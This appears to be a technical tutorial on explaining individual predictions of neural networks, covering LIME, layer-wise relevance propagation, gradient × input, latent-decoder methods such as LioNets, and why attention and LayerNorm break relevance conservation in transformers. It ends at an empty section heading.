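# Extending Local Explanation Methods to Transformers: Attention, Attribution and Latent Decoders

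## What are local explanations, and what is new in a transformer?

A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The models here are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights used in that arithmetic, and nobody can read those weights as rules. If a network marks a text message as spam, a local explanation might list the words that raised the spam score and the words that lowered it. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking the words that matter most to the network's accuracy over thousands of messages.

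*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that features that are important across a model may matter little near a given input, and vice versa. An explanation that is right at one level can therefore be wrong at the other.

Researchers designed many local explanation methods for feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks. Most language models now use the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer shares many parts with these earlier networks, but two of its core operations, attention and layer normalisation, rescale information by factors that depend on the input, so methods that assume fixed weights need rethinking.

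Most of these methods produce an attribution, a local explanation that gives each part of the input one score. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ estimates the importance of token $i$ to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes rules, comparable examples and counterfactuals. A list of separate scores cannot record a match between two tokens. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence, where the verdict is supported by the name "Rodney" appearing in both.

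### Three families of methods

One family of local explanation methods fits a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear model that imitates the network near one input. The best-known example is LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues. For a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words, runs the network on each altered text and records the output. It then fits a linear model whose inputs mark each word as present (1) or absent (0), giving more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original. The coefficients are the explanation, and the number of words that get one is usually capped. LIME doesn't need access to the network's interior. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen data. This accuracy was misleading, because the classifier relied on words with no bearing on religion.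 For one post, LIME's explanation gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Another family of methods uses the network's internals, sending a quantity backwards from the output to the input. This quantity may be a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes, or a share of the output score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed the second approach for image classifiers and called it layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *What is relevant in a text document?* extended it to text, where each input variable receives a signed value that counts for or against a class. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one run through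 the network, while LIME needs thousands of runs. However, backward methods need a sensible rule for every kind of layer.

A local explanation method can also perturb the network's internal vectors instead of its inputs. A small change to the input can cause a large change deep inside the network, so two texts that differ by a word may lie far apart in the space the network uses to make its prediction. Methods of this kind alter the internal vector slightly, then have to translate it into something a person can read. *LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2019) trains a decoder to do this and fits a linear surrogate to the decoded inputs.

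### How credit passes through a linear layer

The simplest backward method is gradient × input. For a network output $f$ and an input value $x_i$, the attribution is

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative gives the change in output per unit of input, and multiplying by the input scales this change by the amount of input present. In a language model, each token enters as a vector, so the token's score is the sum of these products over the vector's coordinates.

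LRP works one layer at a time. Suppose the layer above has given output neuron $j$ a relevance $R_j$. In the basic rule for a linear layer, which *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) calls LRP-0, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_m x_m w_{mj}} \, R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$, and the denominator is the neuron's total. For example, a neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 3, 2 and −1 has contributions of 3, 4 and −3 and an output of 4. If the relevance at the top is the output, the inputs receive 3, 4 and −3, which add up to 4. If the neuron is deeper in a network and receives a relevance of 8 from the layer above, the shares double to 6, 8 and −6 and add up to 8. This property, called conservation, means that the relevance entering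 a layer from above equals the relevance it passes below. When every layer conserves relevance, the scores on the input add up to the output, so each score can be treated as a share of the prediction.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states that the rule's conservation is exact for layers without bias terms, the constants that many layers add to their totals. If the neuron above had a bias of 1, its output would be 5, but the inputs could account for only 4. The rule's denominator can also come close to zero, so implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to it.

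For a linear function without a bias, gradient × input and LRP give identical scores, because the derivative is just the weight, and the scores add up to the output. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the output is 1 and both derivatives are 1, so the gradient × input scores add up to 2. The scores do add up to the output in a network of ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero) if it has no biases, since around almost any input it acts as a linear map. Sarpong and Commey are therefore slightly too strict when they write that this holds only for linear functions, and they themselves list the result that a common form of LRP reduces to gradient × input on such networks. In an ordinary feedforward ReLU network, only the biases keep the scores from adding up to the output. A transformer is much further from linear, because it multiplies and divides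 quantities that all depend on the input.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that it looks up in a learned table. In the original design it adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The network then keeps one running vector per position, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the network as a stack of blocks, each of which computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it.

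Each block begins with attention, and attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Within a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$. This gives the scores. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the head then forms the weighted sum of the values:

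$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Another matrix maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the outputs of all heads to the vector at position $i$. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight on later positions to zero.

The feedforward layer then multiplies each position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, multiplies by another matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream. It processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them.

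Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes two arrangements, "post-norm" and "pre-norm". The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises after each addition to the residual stream. Pre-norm normalises the input to attention and to the feedforward layer and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Modern models use pre-norm, according to Ferrando and colleagues, and some, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction of the mean. In every version the divisor depends on the vector, so doubling all the entries hardly changes the output.

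Every standard transformer block still contains a feedforward layer, although people sometimes say that attention replaced these layers. Attention instead replaces the fixed connections between positions. In a convolutional network, training fixes how strongly a word influences the word two places to its right. A recurrent network carries information along the text step by step, through the same learned transition each time. In a transformer, the strength of the link between two positions is the attention weight $a_{ij}$, which the head computes afresh for each text from that text's tokens. Training fixes only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values.

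If the weights $a_{ij}$ were held constant, the sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ would be a linear layer, and the basic LRP rule would apply to it directly. But a token affects the sum through both its value and its key, and its key also changes the weights on all the other tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm as the two places where gradient × input breaks conservation.

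The residual stream offers one easy decomposition. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding, all the head outputs and all the feedforward outputs at that position. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split the model's output score into one term per component. (Pre-norm models apply a last LayerNorm before the output, so the split is exact only if one treats its divisor as a constant.) But these terms belong to heads and layers, and a head in the twentieth block works on vectors that already mix information from many tokens. Explaining the output in terms of the input words therefore still requires tracing each component's contribution back to them.

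### Which output the explanation concerns

An attribution explains a single number, and transformers produce that number in different ways. BERT (Devlin et al., 2019) reads a whole text at once, without a mask. To build a classifier on it, engineers place a special marker at the start of the input and use the final vector at that position as a summary of the text. A small output layer turns this vector into a score for each class. The attribution explains the score for one class, such as "spam", and every token can affect that score.

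A generative model such as GPT predicts the next token. It uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities. A local explanation of such a model concerns the score of one candidate token given the text so far. An answer of fifty tokens contains fifty such predictions, and each generated token joins the input for the next. Explaining the whole answer therefore requires choosing how to combine the explanations of these predictions.

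A word's score also depends on whether the method explains a logit or a probability. The original LIME explains a probability, while Sarpong and Commey define their attributions on the logit. A word that raises the logits of all candidate tokens equally leaves every probability unchanged, so it can receive a large score for the logit and none for the probability.

### A head with two tokens

An attention head with a fixed query of 1 and two tokens, the numbers 2 and 1, illustrates these operations. Each token is its own key and value. The keys have dimension 1, so dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ has no effect.

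| Token (key and value) | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Sum | | 10.107 | 1.000 | 1.731 |

The output is 1.731. Raising the larger token from 2 to 3 would increase the output to 2.462 if the weights stayed the same. But the weights change to 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 2.762. The difference of 0.3 comes from the key. The smaller token's weight drops by more than half, although the token itself has not changed.

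### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights such as 0.731 and 0.269 describe what the head computed. These weights look like an explanation because they are positive, they add up to 1, and the larger one falls on the larger token. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

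An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though users would learn nothing from them about how the model works. Sun therefore treats usefulness to the user as a third, separate property.

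Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also advise against calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out, so someone can always find an input where the two differ. They ask instead how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

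## How did latent-space explainers work before transformers?

The vectors that a network can compute at a given layer make up that layer's latent space. LioNets perturbs and decodes vectors from the penultimate layer, the last before the output. The first version dates from 2019, and Mollas and colleagues published a revision with more experiments in *Applied Intelligence* in 2023. Neither version includes a transformer, but the experiments show what such a method requires of a network.

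### Why vary the inside of the network?

LioNets was a response to two weaknesses of LIME. LIME alters a text by deleting words, so it can produce only $2^n$ versions of a text with $n$ different words, counting the original. Mollas and colleagues give the example of a six-word sentence, which has 64 versions. LIME still draws 5,000 samples, so it uses each version many times.

LIME alters a text by removing words, so a six-word text has only 64 possible versions. That is plenty to fit a linear model with seven coefficients, one for each word plus a constant. The number of versions also doubles with every extra word and passes a million at twenty words. A more serious limit is that LIME only removes words, so it cannot show how the network would respond to a word that isn't in the original. Many of the shortened texts are also unlike anything in the training data.

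The other weakness concerns distance. In 2019 Mollas and colleagues took the comment "aliens really, Mexicans are people too", which their network correctly classed as not hateful, and made neighbours by changing one feature at a time. LIME's neighbours lay 0.40 from the comment in the input space but 0.94 from it in the latent space. LioNets' vectors lay only 0.22 from it in the latent space, but 0.76 from it in the input space once decoded. Each method's neighbours were close to the comment only in the space where the method made them. The distance of 0.22 was also measured before decoding. The surrogate learns from the decoded texts, but Mollas and colleagues don't report how far these lie from the comment in the latent space after a second pass through the network.

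Mollas and colleagues show the opposite effect with a toy example in their later version. In a network with six inputs and four latent coordinates, they altered an input by a distance of 0.38, and its latent vector hardly changed. A network can enlarge some differences between inputs and shrink others, so distance in the input space is a poor guide to which inputs the network represents as similar.

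### How LioNets builds an explanation

LioNets uses the latent space of the network it explains. Its encoder consists of that network's trained layers up to the penultimate one, with their weights fixed. A separate network, the latent decoder, learns to rebuild each training input from its penultimate-layer vector. Other text explainers, such as xSPELLS and XPROAX, use the latent space of a separate autoencoder (a network that compresses inputs into vectors and rebuilds them).

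To explain one prediction, LioNets runs the input through the network and keeps the penultimate layer's vector. For each coordinate, it then makes three copies of the vector and adds weak, normal or strong random noise to that coordinate. Normal noise uses the coordinate's standard deviation over the training data, weak noise uses half of it and strong noise uses double. If a new value falls outside the range seen in training, LioNets moves it to the nearest end of the range. A vector with 500 coordinates yields 1,500 neighbours. If the user wants more, LioNets picks several coordinates at random and adds weak noise to all of them at once. Mollas and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 neighbours for latent spaces of more than 500 dimensions.

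Mollas and colleagues describe the procedure as deterministic, but it adds random noise, so this is true only if the user fixes the random seed. Their pseudocode draws the noise around the coordinate's training average instead of around zero, so a coordinate with a positive average tends to move upwards. The 2019 version had no noise and multiplied one coordinate at a time by a few fixed factors, including zero.

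The decoder then turns every altered vector into an input $\tilde{x}_k$, and the network makes a prediction $f(\tilde{x}_k)$ for it. Each neighbour receives a weight $w_k$ that falls as its latent distance from the original vector grows. Finally, LioNets fits a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta,\, b} \; \sum_k w_k \left( f(\tilde{x}_k) - b - \beta \cdot \tilde{x}_k \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

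The coefficients $\beta$ are the explanation, $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mollas and colleagues preferred ridge regression to lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Lasso gives shorter explanations, but they expected it to fit the neighbourhood less well.

The network makes its predictions from the decoded texts, so each text is paired with the network's own prediction for it even when the decoder is poor. But the weight $w_k$ depends on the vector before decoding, so a decoded text that is very different from the original can still count as a close neighbour. LioNets does not check for round-trip consistency, which means that feeding a decoded text back to the network yields nearly the vector it was decoded from.

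Decoded texts can contain words that the original lacks, and the regression gives these words coefficients too. Mollas and colleagues call them counterfactual words. LIME cannot produce them because it only deletes words from the original. In one comment, replacing an unknown word with "these", a counterfactual word from LioNets, raised the network's predicted probability of hate speech from 73.03% to 74.97%.

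### Two decoders for text

Mollas and colleagues trained one text classifier on 5,574 SMS messages, of which 747 were spam. Each message entered the network as 1,000 TF-IDF values, one per word in the vocabulary. A word's value rises with its frequency in the message and falls with its frequency across the collection. The penultimate layer had 500 dimensions. They found it easy to build a decoder for this kind of input by roughly reversing the classifier's architecture.

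The decoder's average error on test messages was 0.0024 per word feature. This is low largely because a message contains only about eleven of the 1,000 words, so most features are zero. If the vectors have length 1, as in standard TF-IDF software, a decoder that always returned an empty message would have an error of about 0.003. The decoded examples are more informative. One test message, which preprocessing had reduced to an alphabetical list of words, lost "each", "even", "never" and "reason", gained "for", "it", "the" and "you", and was otherwise unchanged. Across the test set, the classifier's predictions for decoded messages closely matched its predictions for the originals, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 97.04%.

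The other text classifier was a recurrent network for hate speech, trained on a set of 998 comments. It read up to 50 words in order, each as a 50-dimensional embedding, and again had 500 dimensions in its penultimate layer. At each of the 50 positions, its decoder had to choose among 1,000 vocabulary words and a symbol for unknown words. Mollas and colleagues report that this decoder was much harder to train and took a lot of experimentation. There were also too few comments, so they added about 3,000 unlabelled sentences from another collection. In their 2021 preprint, they had instead trained the decoder on both the training and test comments, so its reconstructions of the test comments were weak evidence.

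The finished decoder usually kept most of the words but moved some. For example, it turned "UKN is the UKN that comes out of UKN dream", where UKN marks an unknown word, into "is UKN that comes out of of dream UKN". The classifier usually assigned the same label to both versions of a comment, with an F1 score of 99.00% on test data. This agreement shows that the decoded text keeps what the classifier responds to, but not that the text is readable.

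### The Altruist score

Mollas and colleagues compared LioNets with other methods using *Altruist* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2020), a test they had designed for tabular data. The test slightly raises and lowers each feature's value and checks whether the prediction changes as the feature's importance implies. If the importance is positive, the prediction should move in the same direction as the value. If it is negative, the prediction should move in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, the prediction should stay within a tolerance, by default 0.01. An importance counts as untruthful if it fails the check when the value is raised or when it is lowered. The Altruist score is the share of untruthful importances, so lower is better.

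In one case, a classifier gave a banknote an 81.45% probability of being fake. LIME assigned a negative importance to the feature variance, which had the value 0.38, so raising it should have lowered the probability. But raising it to 0.74 increased the probability to 93.49%, and lowering it to 0.02 reduced the probability to 56.46%, which shows that LIME had the sign wrong.

The test gives sensible results on a logistic regression, whose coefficients are known. On the banknote data, none of the model's own coefficients were untruthful, while 49.74% of LIME's importances for it were. Results for random forests are harder to interpret, since LIME's importances and the forest's built-in ones were each more than 91% untruthful on the same data. A random forest's output changes in steps, so a small change to an input often has no effect, and any non-zero importance then fails the test. A high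 Altruist score can therefore come from the model's stepped output as well as from a bad explanation.

The score also ignores size, so an explanation that got every sign right but ranked the features in reverse order would score a perfect 0%. Gradient × input has an advantage on this score, because the sign of a gradient is by definition the direction in which the output moves after a small increase in the input, and multiplying by a positive input keeps that sign.

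For text, Mollas and colleagues scored only the words that occur in the message. Besides the two text classifiers, they tested two networks on simulated aircraft engine data, with readings from 14 sensors over 50 time steps. One network predicted whether an engine needed maintenance, and the other predicted how long it would last. The table gives the test-set scores from the later version, based on random samples of 200 examples.

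| Method | SMS spam | Hate speech | Engine maintenance | Engine lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 33.94% | 36.10% | 45.04% | 28.71% |
| LioNets | 36.27% | 46.67% | 35.00% | 29.75% |
| LioNets with word deletions | 33.15% | 27.87% | – | – |
| Gradient × input | 28.90% | – | 19.18% | 21.57% |
| LRP | 54.86% | 42.83% | 49.82% | 29.79% |

Gradient × input scored best in every test where Mollas and colleagues ran it, and it needs no decoder and no neighbourhood. They left it out of the hate-speech test because their software did not support it for embeddings, although the method itself can handle them. They attributed LRP's poor result on SMS spam to the network's recurrent layers.

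In its original form, LioNets beat LIME in only one of the four test columns. Mollas and colleagues report averages of 29.62% for LioNets and 33.59% for LIME over training and test data, but the LioNets figure uses the variant with word deletions for both text tasks. With the original form throughout, the average is 34.33%, slightly worse than LIME's.

The scores also differ between versions of the work. On SMS test messages, LioNets scored 19.47% in the 2021 preprint and 36.27% in the later version, while gradient × input scored 3.03% and then 28.90%. The classifier's balanced accuracy was the same in both versions. Differences of two or three points in the table therefore mean little. The gap on hate speech is larger, and Mollas and colleagues found its cause.

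### Why LioNets needed word deletions

The decoded neighbours of hate-speech comments contained new words related to the original ones, but some of the original words never disappeared completely. If a word occurred twice, the decoder might drop one occurrence and keep the other. Other words only changed position.

A regression cannot measure the effect of removing a word if that word is present in every neighbour. The word's column in the data then has the same value in every row, so the constant $b$ can absorb its contribution. The ridge penalty pushes the word's coefficient to zero, however much the network depends on the word.

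To fix this, Mollas and colleagues borrowed from LIME. For each distinct word in the comment, they added one neighbour with that word deleted. This added about sixteen texts per test comment to a neighbourhood of perhaps 2,000. The share of untruthful importances fell from 46.67% to 27.87%, compared with 36.10% for LIME.

A few ordinary deletions thus improved the explanation more than the choice of latent space did. Combining deletions with decoded neighbours may still work better than using either alone, since the combination beat LIME. But LIME deletes many words at once, and Mollas and colleagues didn't test single-word deletions alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the decoded neighbours contributed.

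### A very low fitting error

LioNets had much higher fidelity than LIME, meaning that its surrogate agreed more closely with the network. Its mean absolute error on SMS test data was 0.0002, against 0.0130 for LIME. On hate speech, its error was 0.0024, against 0.0220 for LIME. Mollas and colleagues conclude that LioNets produces the better surrogate.

An error this small can also mean that the network's predictions barely varied. Suppose its predictions for three neighbours are 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102. A surrogate that always outputs 0.101, whatever the words, has a mean error of 0.0007. If the predictions are instead 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a surrogate that misses each by 0.05 has an error over seventy times larger, yet it captures nearly all of the variation. $R^2$, which compares the errors with the spread of the predictions, would be 0 in the first case and about 0.98 in the second. Mollas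 and colleagues list $R^2$ among their measures but report only the mean absolute error in their results table.

Their worked examples suggest that predictions varied little, at least for some texts. The classifier gave one SMS message a 10.27% probability of being spam. Deleting "Congrats" lowered this to 10.15%, and deleting "mail" raised it to 10.36%. Both changes are about 0.001, a tenth of Altruist's default tolerance. The effects in the 2019 paper were even smaller. Removing "are" from the comment about aliens lowered the probability of hate speech from 0.00208 to 0.00197. LioNets got the sign of this effect right and LIME got it wrong, but such a small effect would hardly matter to a user.

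The SMS surrogate also has 1,000 coefficients for some 2,000 neighbours, so it can fit them closely without having found any general pattern. In 2019, Mollas and colleagues wrote that overfitting the neighbourhood was the goal. LIME's error is higher because its task is harder, as deleting half of a message can change the prediction a great deal. A fair comparison would test both surrogates on the same altered texts.

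The engine data offer better evidence that LioNets can find inputs that affect a prediction. One network gave an engine an 87.28% probability of needing maintenance, and LioNets pointed to recent readings from sensor 15. When Mollas and colleagues subtracted 0.15 from the positively influential readings among the last 20, the probability fell to 30.40%. They chose this case themselves, and it doesn't show that LIME would have missed the sensor.

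### Decoding without a surrogate

A decoded input can also serve as an explanation by itself. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) proposed ClaDec, which freezes an image classifier and trains a decoder to rebuild images from the vector at a chosen layer. Details the layer has discarded should come out blurred or replaced by something typical.

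Decoders themselves blur images, so a viewer could mistakenly attribute the decoder's errors to the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos train an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture and show its reconstruction next to ClaDec's. They attribute a loss to the classifier only if it is absent from the autoencoder's reconstruction. For pictures of handbags, the autoencoder preserved the shades of grey fairly well, while ClaDec produced bags of typical shape in a nearly uniform grey. Schneider and Vlachos infer that the classifier makes little use of exact shades. LioNets has no such reference, so its users cannot tell whether a word vanished because the network does not use it or because the decoder is weak.

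Schneider and Vlachos also trained new classifiers on the reconstructed images. For the last layer, which has only ten numbers, ClaDec's images were much less like the originals than the autoencoder's, with a reconstruction loss of 28.1 against 7.3. But a classifier trained on ClaDec's images was more accurate, at 90.4% against 84.5%. The ten numbers are the original classifier's scores for the ten classes, and that classifier was itself 90.4% accurate, which helps explain the result. The advantage did not hold generally. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), Schneider and Vlachos used other networks, and the autoencoder's images gave higher accuracy at the last layer on two of three datasets, by 12 percentage points in one case. ClaDec usually remained ahead at earlier layers.

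In another experiment, from 2020, they decoded the last convolutional layer of a classifier before any training, when its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance. The reconstruction loss was 5.4, lower than the 6.1 after full training. Random weights scramble an image but keep most of its information, whereas training discards information irrelevant to the task. A good reconstruction from any latent decoder therefore shows that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it.

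They also tried training the decoder by rewarding images that the classifier assigned to the right class. With this reward alone, the decoder produced black-and-white patterns that people could not recognise, although a new classifier trained on them was 91.1% accurate. Giving some weight to resemblance to the original image was enough to restore recognisable shapes.

### What these methods take from their networks

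LioNets assumes that the network condenses each input into one fixed-size vector. An SMS message becomes 500 numbers whether it has five words or thirty, so changing one coordinate is the same operation for every message. At 500 numbers, the vector is also smaller than the input, which has 1,000 for an SMS message and 2,500 for a comment. Mollas and colleagues count this as an advantage because distances measure similarity less reliably as the number of dimensions grows.

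The method also assumes that a decoder can rebuild the input from this vector. Training a classifier makes this harder, as the experiment with random weights showed, and rebuilding the input was already difficult with the recurrent network for hate speech. A transformer also has no single vector by default, because it keeps a separate one for every token and its internal state grows with the text.

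Mollas and colleagues did not test LioNets on a transformer. In the conclusion of the later version of their paper, they write that it would be interesting to investigate "non-traditional neural networks, such as transformers", and they cite BERT. They also hoped to build a version of LioNets that did not need the user to supply a decoder. The same group's later method for transformers, Optimus, used attention weights instead.

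## Why do gradient explanations stop adding up in a transformer?

Gradient × input did best in the LioNets comparisons, so it is an obvious method to try on a transformer. Its scores add up to the output in a feedforward ReLU network without biases, but not in a transformer. Ali and colleagues worked out how attention heads and LayerNorm cause the difference.

### Gradient × input as a relevance rule

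Ali and colleagues used the chain rule of calculus to express gradient × input in LRP's layer-by-layer terms. Suppose a component turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$, and let the relevance of any number in the network be its value times the derivative of the final output $f$ with respect to it. Then

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear layer without a bias, the derivative is the weight $w_{ij}$, and the formula becomes the basic LRP rule. For any other component, comparing the sum of the $R(x_i)$ with the sum of the $R(y_j)$ shows whether that component conserves relevance.

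The scores add up to $\sum_i x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same proportion. If raising every input by 1% raises the output by 1%, the scores add up to the output. If the output rises by about 2%, as it does for the product $x_1 x_2$, they add up to twice the output. If the output doesn't change, they add up to zero.

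### Attention heads

Making all the tokens larger affects an attention head in two ways. The values grow, and so do the gaps between the scores, which concentrates the softmax on the highest-scoring tokens. Take one position, whose head output is $o = \sum_j a_j x_j$, with scores $s_j$ and attention weights $a_j$. (Ali and colleagues leave out the value matrix here, because it can count as a separate linear layer.) The relevance of the tokens that the head attends to adds up to

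$$\sum_j R(x_j) = R(o) + \mathrm{Cov}_a(s, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o}$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_a$ is the covariance between scores and tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its attention weight. The query comes from a token too, and its relevance equals the same covariance term again. The total surplus is therefore twice the covariance term. Ali and colleagues state this result for scores and tokens that average zero, but the more general equation in their appendix gives the same surplus without that assumption.

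The head from the earlier example has a fixed query of 1, the tokens 2 and 1, attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and an output of 1.731. The derivative of the output with respect to token $j$ is $a_j + a_j (x_j - o)$. The $a_j$ on its own is the effect through the value, and the rest is the effect through the key. Multiplying each part by the token gives these scores:

| Token | Through the value | Through the key | Gradient × input |
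|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.462 | 0.393 | 1.855 |
| 1 | 0.269 | −0.197 | 0.072 |
| Sum | 1.731 | 0.197 | 1.928 |

The values alone add up to the output, so everything in the key column is excess. The smaller token has a negative entry in that column because a larger key would draw weight away from the token 2. Including the query adds 0.197 and brings the total to 2.124, 23% more than the output.

The surplus can also be negative. If the tokens with the highest scores push the output down, the relevance adds up to less than it should. The covariance is zero when all the scores are equal or one token has all the weight. Some heads therefore get too much credit in an explanation and others too little, depending on how they spread their attention.

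### LayerNorm

LayerNorm does far more damage to the sum. Let $c_i$ be an entry of the vector after subtracting the mean, $v$ the variance of the entries, and $\epsilon$ the small constant that prevents division by zero. If every entry grows by a factor $t$, the output is

$$y_i(t) = \frac{t \, c_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + t^2 v}}$$

and its derivative at $t = 1$ is $y_i \cdot \epsilon / (\epsilon + v)$. It follows that

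$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + v} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Making the input larger leaves LayerNorm's output almost unchanged, so the derivative in that direction is close to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and a variance of 1, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance passes through the layer, so a relevance of 100 above it becomes 0.001 below it. Ali and colleagues define the mean and variance across tokens, whereas a standard LayerNorm takes them across the entries of one token's vector, but the algebra is the same.

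The individual scores can still be nonzero. Suppose a vector has the entries 1, 1, −1 and −1, and we want to explain its first entry after normalisation, which is also 1. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, gradient × input gives the four entries scores of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. These scores correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they add up to zero rather than 1, so they cannot be shares of the output.

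### Residual connections and biases

A residual connection is an addition, so it conserves relevance, but its effect on the total depends on where the LayerNorms are. In a pre-norm model, relevance on the residual stream passes a block unchanged, while relevance assigned to the block's output goes back through a LayerNorm and mostly disappears. If the total above a block is 10, with 6 on the stream and 4 on the block's output, about 6 remains below the block.

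Most pre-norm models also apply a LayerNorm just before the output, which leaves a total close to zero at the top of the stack. If the last block's addition accounts for 4 of that total, the rest of the stream must account for about −4, which is the total that remains below the block. The token scores can therefore sum to a negative number even when the output is positive. In a post-norm model, the stream itself passes through every LayerNorm, so the total falls to nearly zero at each one. The sum over the tokens then reflects only what the operations below the lowest LayerNorm add or remove.

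Biases also keep the scores from adding up, as they do in other networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting all biases to zero to check an LRP implementation, since the scores should then add up to the logit exactly. Whether the missing relevance counts as lost depends partly on how one accounts for the biases. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats it as preserved, because a bias can be seen as the weight on an extra neuron whose value is always 1.

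Position vectors can cause a similar gap. When a model adds a position vector to each word's embedding, the position vector receives some of the relevance, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that the relevance scores don't add up if an explanation leaves this part out.

### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues repaired both components in the same way. When they compute the explanation, they treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants. A head then becomes a linear layer whose weights happen to be the attention weights, and LayerNorm becomes a subtraction of the mean followed by multiplication by a fixed number. The basic LRP rule applies to both. For the head it reads

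$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ji} \, x_i}{\sum_m a_{jm} \, x_m} \, R(o_j)$$

where $a_{ji}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to token $i$.

This rule can be implemented with an existing operation in deep-learning software, usually called "detach", which keeps a computed number but stops gradients from flowing through it. Detaching the attention weights and the divisors and then running ordinary gradient × input gives the same scores as the rule. It is also slightly faster, averaging 0.012 seconds per SST-2 sentence compared with 0.017 for plain gradient × input.

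In the example with two tokens, the scores are now 1.462 and 0.269, which add up to the output of 1.731. For the vector with entries 1, 1, −1 and −1, the scores are 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

Arras and colleagues note that the rule for attention is the same as an earlier one for recurrent networks, which multiply a signal by a gate that controls how much of it passes. The earlier rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The constant-weight rule is still in use. *RelP* (2025) applies it to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a 2026 method that also holds attention and the LayerNorm statistics fixed.

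### The conservation test

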